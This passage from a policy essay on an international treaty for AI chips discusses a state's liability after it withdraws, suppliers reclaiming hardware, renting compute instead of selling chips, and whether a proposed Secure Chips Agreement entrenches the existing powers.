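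A state that leaves a treaty can still be held liable for breaches it committed as a member. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal doesn't cancel obligations that arose before it, and in 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that states remain responsible for breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed before they leave. The International Criminal Court has applied the same principle to individuals. The Philippines left the Court in 2019, but its former president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested in 2025 over killings that took place while it was still a member. His arrest required a later Philippine government willing to hand him over. Liability may therefore worry officials who expect to lose power one day, but it is unlikely to restrain a government that is secure in power at the time of the breach.

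Suppliers could also demand their chips back. In the same 2009 resolution, the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to have material and equipment returned if the buyer left or broke its safeguards agreement. Returning 10,000 H100s would mean giving up roughly $310 million of hardware, at about $31,000 per chip, but a government that had just broken a treaty to use them wouldn't return them. Chips that need regular permission to run would solve this, if engineers could make them hard to tamper with. But many governments would refuse to depend on chips that a rival could switch off, and a state with its own chip industry wouldn't have to. It would be simpler to rent states computing time in other members' data centres instead of selling them chips, because they would then have nothing to return.

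None of these remedies would work well against a state that had already copied a dangerous model. The US–China draft would still allow force against such a state after it left the treaty, but that threat would be no stronger against a nuclear power than before.

### Whether denial entrenches the existing powers

A few rich countries control most of the benefits that a suspended member would lose. Belfield expects some states, especially large chip importers in the Gulf, to complain that his Secure Chips Agreement creates two classes of states, a complaint also made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A poor country could also suspect that supplier countries' safety standards were really meant to protect their own companies from competition.

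Belfield replies that the US already restricts advanced chips worldwide and will continue to do so. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least give excluded states a way to earn access, and the agency would have to share the benefits of AI as well as police it. His claim that the controls cut China off from all advanced chips is out of date, because by November 2026 China could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. A government that can already bargain with Washington for chips has less reason to accept inspections to get them.

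The reply also compares the agreement only with the present controls, and a system can be fairer than those and still be unfair. Its fairness depends largely on whether the suppliers accept the same limits as their customers. The draft from Scher and colleagues is better than the nuclear treaty in this respect, because its cap would also bind the US and China, but it leaves those two in charge of the rules. An excluded state would have more reason to trust the arrangement if passing a published test gave it an enforceable right to buy chips, and if the states selling them couldn't block the result on their own.
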